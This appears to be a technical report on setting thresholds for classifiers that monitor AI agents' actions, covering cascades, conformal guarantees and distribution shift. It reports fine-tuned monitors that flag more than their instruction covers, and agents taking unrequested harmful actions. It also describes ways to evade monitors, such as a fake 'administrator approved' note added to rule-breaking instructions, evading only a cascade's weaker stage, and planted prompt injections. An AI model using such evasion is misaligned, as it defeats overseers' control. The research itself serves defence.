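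How much a false alarm disrupts the work depends on what happens after the block. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed, so Anthropic estimates that a false alarm leads to a single retry. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. On average, a session reaches twenty false alarms after about 5,000 checked actions at an FPR of 0.4%, and after about 235 at an FPR of 8.5%.

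Blocking also changes what the agent tries next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, accounts for this by adding a term to the rule, so that the monitor should block only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds any extra loss likely to follow from the block. Ray tested the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. Small prompted models screened the agent's tool calls, and the agent ran 949 episodes under each condition.

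| | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 45 | 25% |
| Lenient monitor | 12% | 30 | 24% |
| Strict monitor | 78% | 4 | 18% |

The lenient monitor's improvement could be due to chance. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without it, 29 attacks succeeded only without the monitor, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Developers can't find attacks that succeed only with the monitor by studying recorded actions, because the recorded agent was never blocked. After choosing a threshold on recordings, they should also test that threshold with the monitor running.

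### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers

If people check the flags, their time limits how many the monitor can raise. If each check takes five minutes, one reviewer can handle 96 flags in an eight-hour day, and the 4,826 flags in the running example would need about 50 reviewers. A team of five could check 480, which requires an FPR below 0.05%. To stay within that limit, the developer sorts a typical day's actions from highest to lowest score and sets the threshold just above the 481st score.

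The cost rule still shows whether the team is too small. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a sixth reviewer is worth hiring as long as the next 96 flags contain at least one harmful action.

The cloud data company Snowflake reports that its reviewers checked 610 sessions from its internal data that a detector had flagged for dangerous agent activity. The detector assesses whole sessions rather than single actions, and apparently uses prompted models. Reviewers confirmed 21 sessions as dangerous and found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work. They classed two more as candidates and couldn't settle the other 26 without more context. Precision was therefore 3.4%, which means reviewers read about 29 sessions for each one they confirmed. It would be 8% if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be dangerous.

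Most of the false alarms were tasks such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context. A higher threshold would therefore probably have removed confirmed cases along with the false alarms, and it would help more to give the detector access to records of who had authorised what.

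These figures come from Snowflake, which is building the detector into its own product and says they do not represent accuracy in production. Nobody reviewed the unflagged sessions, so the detector's false negative rate is unknown. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% and 6.3% of flagged sessions, which are the closest figures from an AI developer and fall in the same range. Anthropic counted only harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, so the share of justified flags may have been higher.

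Low precision can also reduce the share of harmful actions that are stopped, because reviewers who see mostly harmless cases may start to approve everything. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen. If a monitor has a recall of 83% and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions it flags, together they stop only 66% of harmful actions.

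### Why AUC can favour the wrong classifier

With a limit of 480 flags a day, the developer needs the classifier with the best recall at an FPR below 0.05%. The AUC averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%, so nearly all of it comes from thresholds that would exceed this limit.

Two hypothetical classifiers rank harmful actions differently. Classifier A scores 70% of harmful actions above every harmless one, but the other 30% get the same spread of scores as harmless actions. Classifier B spreads all harmful actions evenly among the highest-scoring 10% of harmless ones.

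| | AUC | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.4% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR | Log-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 73% | 0.71 |
| Classifier B | 0.95 | 1% | 4% | 100% | 0.21 |

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, or 3,996 false alarms a day, classifier A catches 701 of the 1,000 harmful actions and classifier B catches 40, even though B has the higher AUC.

The last column uses the low-FPR version of AUC mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in their study of classifiers that reuse a model's activations, because they found recall at any single FPR too noisy. Martin and Roger scale it to run from 0 to 1. With *f* for the FPR,

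log-scaled AUC = (1/ln 100) × ∫ recall(f) df/f, taken from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

Dividing by *f* gives each tenfold range of FPR the same weight, so recall at FPRs between 0.1% and 1% counts as much as recall at FPRs between 1% and 10%. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.02 rather than 0.5.

Half of the measure still comes from FPRs above 1%, which would mean at least 9,990 false alarms a day in the running example. A developer with few reviewers could move the range down to 0.01%–1%, but would then need a very large test set, because at an FPR of 0.01% even 100,000 harmless actions produce only about ten false alarms. Ray recommends stating the target directly, such as an FNR of at most 5% with an FPR of at most 10%, because no AUC guarantees that a classifier can meet it.

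### Two thresholds and a stronger model

A cascade can use two thresholds instead of one. The cheap classifier passes actions that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a stronger model. If every action costs C₁ to score and a share *s* goes to a model that costs C₂ per call, the average cost per action is

C₁ + s × C₂

The costs of mistakes determine where the thresholds belong. Keep a false alarm at 1 unit and a miss at 100, and suppose that a call to the stronger model costs 0.01. Suppose also that this model misses 17% of the harmful actions it receives and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. For an action with probability *p* of being harmful, the three options cost, on average:

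- pass: 100p
- flag: 1 − p
- ask the stronger model: 0.01 + 17p + 0.004(1 − p)

Passing an action has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 0.017%, and flagging it does when *p* is above about 5.5%. Between those values, the monitor should call the stronger model, so a wide band replaces the single threshold of 1%. Above 5.5%, the harm from the stronger model's misses would outweigh the benefit of preventing false alarms, so calling it would be worse than flagging even if the call were free. A more accurate model would widen the band. The stronger model's error rates will probably be higher on actions in the band than on a typical sample, because the band contains the difficult cases.

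#### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade of this kind, which screened users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage was a trained probe that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, and the second was a prompted Gemini model.

The probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of error rates. The FPR on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50, the FNR had a weight of 5, and the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2. A miss still counts for more than a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, because the weights apply to rates and harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, one percentage point of FPR is 9,990 false alarms and one point of FNR is 10 misses, so a miss counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm. At a prevalence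 of 0.01%, it would count about 1,000 times as much.

A cascade that deferred about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, since deferring 8% of prompts would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending Flash everything, unless the deferred prompts were unusually short. Deferring more than the best share increased the error, presumably because Flash then replaced good verdicts from the probe with worse ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

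The cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. The error bars are wide and overlap for most cascade settings. The researchers also tried many thresholds and picked the best results on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They consider this a small problem because they varied only one parameter.

The gain is still plausible, because Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar one with trained classifiers that screened prompts about biological weapons. Some of their two-stage systems did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many prompts that the second would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly.

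### When the second stage sees only what the first flagged

In Anthropic's cascades, the first stage passes everything that scores below a single threshold and sends the rest to the next stage. Nothing is flagged without a second check, so the first stage can have a high false positive rate without blocking many harmless actions.

The amount of computation then depends mostly on the first stage, because it checks everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a trained system that screens exchanges between users and a chatbot. In one version, the first stage was a separate model about a third of the size of the second, and the second received about 10% of the traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the computation needed to run the larger model on everything, and the first stage accounted for about three-quarters of it. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with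 a probe that needs almost no computation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. By the same arithmetic, the total falls from 43% to 5.5%, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction they report. The finished system refused 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage released more than 99% of what it received.

Retraining only the last layer of the monitored model is another way to reuse its activations. In the biological-weapons study, this slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about 25% as much compute as the monitored model. Using either this method or a probe as a first stage cut the compute needed for the largest classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. None of these tests involved attackers trying to get past the new classifiers.

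Auto mode is a cascade of prompted models that screens actions. Applying the error rates of its two stages to the running example gives the following:

| | Actions checked | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000,000 | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Second stage | 85,849 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

The second stage removes 80,919 false alarms but lets through 104 more harmful actions, or about 778 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Ignoring the cost of running it, the second stage is worth having unless a miss is more than 778 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is approximate because both miss rates come from only 52 overeager actions.

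The 66 harmful actions that the first stage allows never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 93.4%. An attacker can exploit this by evading only the weaker classifier. An upper threshold could recover some of the other 104 misses by preventing the second stage from releasing actions that the first stage scored very high. Catching any of the 66 would require lowering the first threshold, which sends more actions to the second stage.

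Lowering the threshold helps only if the second stage catches harmful actions that the first stage scored too low. In the earlier joint-miss example, the classifier missed 40 of 200 harmful actions, and the judge missed 28 of the same 40. If the classifier deferred all 40 to the judge and flagged the other 160 itself, recall would rise from 80% to 86%. A model with the same 17% FNR as the judge but independent errors would catch about 33 of the 40, raising recall to about 97%. A developer who trains a classifier on a judge's labels and then uses that judge as the second stage will probably get the smaller gain.

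Auto mode also uses the same model for both stages. The second stage's reasoning may correct a mistake in the first stage's verdict, but it can't supply a fact that neither stage receives. The second call adds little computation because it reuses almost all of the first call's. Using a different model for the second stage, or giving it more information, would take more computation per call but would be more likely to resolve cases where the first stage's verdict is uncertain.

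A probe and a text classifier seem to complement each other in this way. On about 7,000 human attempts to get round a model's safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a small text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights using the test data. The finished system keeps the probe's score in the final decision, weighting it at 55% and the text classifier's at 45%.

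### What a conformal guarantee promises

Some developers would rather have a limit on the FNR than a balance of costs. *Conformal calibration* is a method of choosing a threshold that comes with such a limit, and Ray applies it to monitors of tool-using agents. The developer takes *n* harmful actions that played no part in training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target FNR of δ, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where

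k = (n + 1)δ, rounded down

With 199 harmful actions and a target of 5%, *k* is 10, so the monitor flags every action that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions.

The guarantee holds because, if the next harmful action comes from the same source as the other *n*, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the lowest *k* places, which happens with probability *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is at most δ.

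If δ is below 1/(*n* + 1), *k* is zero and there is no score to use as a threshold, so the monitor can keep the guarantee only by flagging everything. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions therefore could not support a limit below 1.9%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 harmful actions, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

Ray's own test had this problem. Twenty-three prompted models scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which broke the rules. Ray calibrated on half of the examples at a time, so each half had only 17 or 18 violations. With a target miss rate of 5%, every model had to block every instruction. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUC of 0.81, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The guarantee covers only misses, so a weak classifier can meet it by blocking most instructions.

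The limit also holds only on average across the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 harmful actions and a target of 1%, the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores. About one such set in twenty would produce a threshold whose true FNR is above 3%.

A limit on misses per action is weaker than a limit per session, because a long session offers many chances for a miss. The simplest way to keep the chance of any miss in a 20-action session below 5% is to divide that target by 20, which gives a limit of 0.25% per action and requires at least 399 labelled harmful actions. Ray shows that calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division. The developer sets the threshold using the lowest-scoring harmful action in each recorded session, and the recorded sessions as a whole must be representative of live ones.

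All of these guarantees assume that the calibration data and the live data are *exchangeable*, meaning that mixing the two and reordering them at random would not change their statistical pattern. The per-action guarantee requires this only for harmful actions, so it still holds if their prevalence changes. But a new kind of harmful action breaks the assumption, and so does a biased calibration set. For example, a threshold calibrated on Anthropic's 52 actions would have a guarantee only for the kinds of harm that people notice. If the developer took the harmful examples from the judge's labels, the guarantee would not cover the kinds of harm that the judge misses.

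An attacker can deliberately break the assumption. Ray added a 16-token note to each of the 35 rule-breaking instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved it. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the FNR rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. If an attacker can raise the FNR on each action by up to η, the limit for a session of H actions rises from δ to δ + Hη. For a session of 20 actions, an η of one percentage point would raise a 5% limit to 25%. A developer who knew the largest possible η could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target. But testing attacks gives only a lower bound on that value, because an untested attack may work better.

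## Testing the classifier on actions unlike its training data

A classifier's error rate is measured on a particular set of actions and may not hold for others. When a company gives its agents a new tool or takes on a new customer, the classifier has to screen actions unlike any in its training data or reference set, and its FNR may be much higher than the one measured earlier. Developers can simulate this change in advance by keeping some kinds of action out of training and testing the classifier on them.

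### How live actions can differ

Let *x* be what the classifier can see of an action and *y* its true status, harmful or harmless.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs *x* changes, but any given *x* is as likely to be harmful as before. Suppose a company's agents have only used the shell and now get a tool that sends commands directly to a database. The rules on what they may delete are the same, but the classifier was not trained on any database commands and may score them almost arbitrarily.

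In *prevalence shift*, the share of actions that are harmful changes, but harmful and harmless actions each look the same as before. A sudden rise in familiar kinds of attacks on a company's agents would have this effect. The FNR, FPR and AUC don't change, but the precision and the number of flags do. If prevalence in the running example rose from 0.1% to 1%, the judge would flag 12,260 actions a day instead of 4,826. Scores that the developer reads as probabilities would be too low until someone adjusted them for the new prevalence.

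*Concept shift* means that the same *x* is now more or less likely to be harmful. Suppose a company starts requiring agents in March to get the owner's approval before deleting a branch. An unapproved deletion that was harmless in February is now harmful, even though the request and the command are identical. The old reference set still has such deletions labelled harmless, so a classifier would score better on it by applying the old rule.

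The kind of shift also depends on the classifier's inputs. Suppose a classifier receives only commands, and 1% of branch deletions are unauthorised in a team whose members keep to their own branches, compared with 20% in a team that shares branches. Moving the classifier from one team to the other is a concept shift, even though no rule changed. If the classifier also received the name of each branch's owner, the move would only change how often each situation came up. Extra information can therefore turn a shift that requires new labels into one that an existing classifier may handle.

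### What theory can promise about new data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Let S be the source of the training data, T the new target data, and H the set of all rules that the classifier could have learned. For any rule *h* in H, and leaving out an allowance for finite samples,

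error on T ≤ error on S + ½d(S, T) + λ

The error is the share of wrong verdicts. The middle term, ½d, measures the difference between old and new actions that rules in H can detect. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on old actions and how often they disagree on new ones. Estimating it doesn't require the true labels, so a developer can approximate it by training a model to tell old actions from new ones. If that model does no better than guessing, the term is small.

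The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single rule can reach on both sets:

λ = the minimum, over all rules *h′* in H, of [error of *h′* on S + error of *h′* on T]

If one rule is accurate on both S and T, λ is close to zero. But if identical commands are harmless in S and harmful in T, every rule misclassifies them in one set or the other. If these commands make up 5% of the actions in each set, λ is at least 5%.

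Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new data. For example, two companies' agents could issue exactly the same commands to a new database tool when only one of the companies allows its agents to empty old tables. The unlabelled actions and the classifier's scores would be identical, so any calculation based on them would give the same answer for both companies, even though the true error rates differ.

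The bound is also too loose to predict the error rate. If a model of a suitable type can tell old actions from new ones 90% of the time, ½*d* is about 0.8, and the bound allows an error rate of over 80%. It also concerns overall error, which is a poor measure when harm is rare. A developer could apply the bound to harmful actions alone, with the FNR as the error. Flagging everything would then produce no errors on old or new harmful actions, so λ would be zero. But measuring *d* would require labels showing which new actions are harmful. Developers can find signs of trouble by comparing unlabelled data, but they need to test the classifier on labelled new actions to rule it out.

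### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues ran such tests on trained probes like the one in their Gemini cascade, which screened users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks.

The researchers trained the probes on short attacks, attacks that emerge over several turns of conversation, ordinary harmless traffic, and harmless security questions, some of which came in conversations. The training data included no long prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made each long prompt by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. They put harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

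No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Ordinary training traffic came from one Google service, while the validation and test traffic came from another. The researchers set each probe's threshold on the validation set, which had only short prompts and no coding requests. The corresponding part of the test set consisted entirely of coding requests.

| Classifier | How it combines the tokens | FNR, short attacks | FNR, long attacks | FPR, long harmless prompts |
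|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | Plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Average with learned weights | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | Highest weighted average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Moving-average linear probe | Highest value of a running average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| MultiMax probe | Sum of the highest token scores from several scoring rules | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
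| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | Average with learned weights | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads the text | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reads the text | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

On short attacks, the attention probe and the rolling-window probe look almost equally good, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would have had little reason to prefer either. The results for Flash Lite show that prompted models can fail in the same way.

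The long attacks contained different requests from the short ones, so the fall in the rolling-window probe's miss rate from 9% to 3% doesn't show that length made attacks easier to catch. The attention probe's 88% miss rate may be partly due to its threshold. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which suggests that it scored all long prompts lower than short ones. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more of the attacks.

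### Why averaging hides a short passage

Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful passage a score of 20 and every other token a score of −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A passage of 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000 gives an average of

(100 × 20 − 900 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.1

The probe flags the prompt. If the same harmful passage is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the other tokens bring the average to −0.998 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

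Learned weights delay this effect but don't remove it. If the attention probe gives a harmful token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens carry 94% of the total weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt they carry only 1.6%, because there are so many ordinary tokens. The weighted average there is about −0.66.

The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. In this example, the highest average is 20 however long the prompt is. A monitor that reads an agent's whole session has the same problem, because one unauthorised deletion may be surrounded by hours of file listings and test output.

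Taking a maximum creates a different risk, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score high by accident. If one window in ten million does so and the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for one of 900,000. Averaging over ten tokens helps, because one odd token can't raise the score on its own. The MultiMax probe lacks this protection and flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A version with twenty scoring rules flagged 82%.

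*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports similar evidence from probes of the reasoning that models write before they answer, on tasks in safety and mathematics. Averaging over tokens gave results close to guessing, while taking the maximum reached an AUC of up to 0.95.

### What long training data cost and what stayed unsolved

Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, as the table shows. Its weighted test error was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling-window probe, which had trained only on short prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. For this kind of shift, changing how the probe combines tokens was nearly as good as collecting the missing data and much cheaper.

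Changing the probe's architecture also reduced error more than repeated training did. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by nearly 4 points. The version they kept often did much worse on the test set than the best of the 100, and they think a more suitable validation set might have fixed this.

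Conversations remained difficult even though the training data included them. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of the attacks that emerged over several turns, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. No classifier did best on every test set. Deliberate evasion is harder to handle than natural shift. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

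### When several things change at once

The safety task of PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026), a text analysis competition, is a more extreme example. Entrants screened reasoning rather than actions. They received a user's question and the reasoning that a model had written in response, and had to decide whether the reasoning was safe. People had labelled the test examples. The main metric was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" classes.

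In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, one entrant, Condrey (2026), fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual text model. It scored 0.834 on the validation set and 0.448 on the test set, where answering at random would have scored about 0.50 and calling everything unsafe would have scored 0.35.

Unsafe examples made up 15% of the training set, 44% of the validation set and 55% of the test set. According to Condrey, the training examples averaged 40 to 56 steps of reasoning in a single language, while the test examples averaged five steps and covered more than fifteen languages. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear which difference made the classifier perform worse.

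Other small models also scored poorly on the same test. Two other teams' systems based on XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.56 and 0.44, and the organisers' own RoBERTa model scored 0.57. The winning system, which combined guard models already trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.75. PAN also reports that thresholds tuned on the validation set did not always transfer to the test set. Condrey's own figures are the only source for the size of the fall from 0.834.

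After seeing the results, Condrey suggested that they arose because validation on familiar data favours features that are missing from new data. The clearest example comes from the competition's other task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones. A marker for the final answer appeared in 94% of the training data and in none of the test data. A classifier for agents' actions could similarly depend on a tool's name or a log's format. A developer can check for this without labels by counting how often each such feature appears in the new data.

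A simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.793 in validation, below XLM-RoBERTa, but 0.500 on the test set, above it. A developer who chose between these two on validation scores would have picked the one that did worse on the test set. The paper also says that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but its own results contradict this. Another model scored lower in validation (0.502) and did even worse on the test set (0.362).

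### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

Harmful examples are rare, so developers often have a language model write some. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes trained on such generated text work on text from other sources in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. These include harmless conversations, such as a request for urgent medical advice.

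GPT-4o generated roughly 8,000 training texts and then rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped texts that were rated 4 to 7 or that GPT-4o was unsure about. GPT-4o also labelled six test sets drawn from other sources, including medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model used tools. The researchers dropped the ambiguous cases from these sets too.

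McKenzie and colleagues checked the labels by rating 20 examples from each test set. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of verdicts and with each other on 78%. Agreement was lower on a multilingual set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% among the researchers. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, the test measures how well the probes keep matching GPT-4o when the text changes, and can't reveal any mistakes GPT-4o makes consistently. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes".

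The best probes had an average AUC of about 0.92 across the six test sets. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe the researchers chose caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55%.

The probes' performance also varied widely between test sets, which the average doesn't show. On the multilingual prompts, they beat every model except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental-health posts, they did worse than almost all of the other models, and the researchers don't know why. These were the only two sets the researchers hadn't used at all during development.

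Averaging over tokens worked better here than taking the highest average over a window, the opposite of the result for Gemini. The texts were short, with average lengths of about 20 to 800 tokens across the test sets, and the stakes often depended on the whole conversation. A developer therefore can't copy the best architecture from another study without testing it on inputs similar in length and kind to those the monitor will screen.

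A classifier trained on synthetic data can also learn to rely on particular words. The researchers had removed texts with the most telltale words, but a model that only counted words could still classify 89% of the training texts correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "minor". One probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A classifier of actions might react to the word "production" in the same way. A developer can test for this by changing one such word in a harmless command and comparing the scores.

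Further training on 32 examples from the new setting, half of them high-stakes, substantially improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted model. The synthetic texts remained useful even when 256 new examples were available. But a balanced set of 32 is hard to collect when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to read about 16,000 randomly chosen actions to find 16 harmful ones.

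### From chat to agents

Labelled conversations are much easier to find than labelled agent transcripts, so it would be useful if a classifier trained on conversations also worked on transcripts. Martin and Roger tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations to recognise users who wanted help with cyberattacks. They then gave the models transcripts of agents doing coding tasks, with a new instruction to look for hidden side tasks, sabotage or attempts to escape oversight.

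The model gained 75% as much as one trained on agent transcripts. In terms of the AUC on the new transcripts,

share recovered = (AUC after cyber training − AUC untrained) / (AUC after agent training − AUC untrained)

Conversations about chemical weapons and film reviews helped less. Adding cyber conversations also improved the model when the researchers already had some agent transcripts, even when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1.

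The comparison is fairly demanding, because the model trained on agent transcripts was also tested on environments it hadn't seen. But the researchers chose the learning rate that worked best on the test transcripts, so the results may be slightly inflated. As in their self-labelling experiment, the models judged whole transcripts, not single actions.

Better performance on new data doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about harm. In another test, Martin and Roger tried to detect reasoning in which a model secretly worked on a second problem. A model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did surprisingly well, partly because the untrained model's scores were so badly calibrated. A classifier trained on an unrelated task is therefore a useful control. Any gain the control shares probably comes from learning to answer in the right format or use the scores sensibly.

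#### When the model ignores the new rule

Martin and Roger also found that fine-tuned models failed to follow their instructions in two ways. In what they call "overflowing", the model applied a broader rule than it was given. After training on cyberattacks, it also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the instruction mentioned only cyberattacks. In "sticking", the model kept applying the rule it had learned in training to familiar data, even when asked a different question. When the researchers showed it conversations like those in training and asked whether the user was French, it tended to answer yes if the request was harmful, though it had answered correctly before training.

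Sticking can cause errors under concept shift, when the rule for judging an action changes. If a classifier has seen thousands of branch deletions under the old rule, it may keep applying that rule after the company edits its instructions. Testing on unfamiliar actions wouldn't reveal this, since Martin and Roger saw the problem when the data were familiar and only the question was new. The developer should instead test familiar actions under a changed rule and check that the verdicts change to match.

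Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and only slightly weakened the model on its original task. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled 3,000 classification examples, each of which trained the model on a single token, with 200,000 ordinary responses of about 4,000 tokens each. The classification examples had little influence on the resulting model. Increasing their weight 125-fold reduced this problem. Training on classification first and instructions second also helped, and left the model about as good at classifying as one trained on classification alone.

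When a rule changes, a probe or a small text classifier that reads only the action needs new labels and retraining, because it has no instructions to edit.

### Time-ordered tests of malware classifiers

Researchers who build malware classifiers faced this problem before there were AI agents. By 2019, published classifiers of Android apps had F1 scores as high as 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, argued that flawed tests had inflated such scores. If researchers split their apps into training and test sets at random, a classifier can be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. In real use, it would have to detect malware newer than any in its training data.

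The researchers retested three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years. They trained only on apps older than every app in the test set and measured performance separately for each later period. The classifiers did worse than the published results suggested, and their performance tended to decline as the test apps became newer.

*TESSERACT* also requires that the harmful and harmless apps in each test period come from that period, and that the test contain a realistic share of malware. If the harmful and harmless apps come from different periods, the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, which would look like detecting malware. Both conditions apply to monitors of agents. For example, if all the harmful actions in a test are synthetic and all the harmless ones come from real logs, a classifier can score well by recognising synthetic text.

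A time-ordered test of a monitor could train it on actions from January to June, set the threshold on actions from July and report results for each month from August to December. The training labels should be the ones the developer had at the end of June. If a user reported in October that an agent had destroyed some files in May, the developer should not change that action's training label, because the report did not exist in June. A late report about an action in September can still correct its test label.

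### Holding out whole groups

Actions can be unfamiliar for reasons other than coming from a new month. A developer can simulate these cases by leaving a whole group of actions out of the training data and testing the classifier on that group.

| Group held out | Change that the test imitates | What the developer has to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Agents get a new tool | Remove shell commands that do the same job as well |
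| An agent | A team switches to a different agent or model | Different agents may have done the same tasks, so remove those tasks from training too |
| A customer | A new customer signs up | Customers may share templates and scripts |
| A time period | Ordinary change over the following months | Use only labels that were available at the time |
| Long sessions | Agents work for longer without a break | Put harmful actions at the start, middle and end |

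All steps from one session belong in the same set, either training or test. If step 40 is in the training set and step 41 is in the test set, the classifier has already trained on the user's request and most of the files in the test example. Assigning individual actions to the sets at random routinely splits sessions this way.

Holding out one kind of group at a time avoids the problem that made the PAN results hard to interpret. If the classifier fails on long sessions but works with new tools, the developer knows what to fix. A final test should combine several changes, since a new customer may well bring both new tools and longer sessions.

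For each held-out group, the developer should also train a second classifier on data that includes the group, and test both on the same actions. Suppose the first classifier misses 60% of harmful database actions. If the second misses 15%, the missing training data caused most of the failure, and a small number of new labels may fix it. If the second also misses 60%, database actions are hard to judge or the classifier lacks information about them, such as who owns the table.

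People should label the held-out actions, because AI judges can also become less accurate on unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed this for AI judges of chatbots' answers.

If only the prevalence shifts, the developer can put a different prevalence into the formula for precision and see how many flags reviewers would face, without running a held-out test.

### Reporting the worst group

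The overall FNR can be low even when most harmful actions in one group get through, as the deletion example showed. The developer should therefore report the FNR and FPR for every group and base the decision to deploy on the worst rates.

The worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance. If 20 groups each contain 20 harmful actions and the true FNR is 15% in all of them, there is about a 75% chance that at least one group will show an FNR of 30% or more. Each group's measured FNR therefore needs a confidence interval. If one group stands out, the developer should label new actions from it and measure again before concluding that the classifier does worse on that group.

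The number of held-out groups also limits what the test can establish. A test that holds out five tools measures the classifier's performance on only five new tools, however many actions each one contributes, and a classifier that does well on all five could still fail on a sixth.

### Setting the threshold on other data again

The developer also has to decide which data to use to set the threshold for these tests. Using the held-out tool would make the results look too good, because the developer won't have labelled actions from a new tool when it arrives. Using the training tools is closer to real use, but classifiers often give familiar actions more extreme scores than unfamiliar ones. A better approach is to use three separate sets of tools, one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. Kramár and colleagues followed this principle by setting thresholds on data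 without coding requests and then testing on coding requests.

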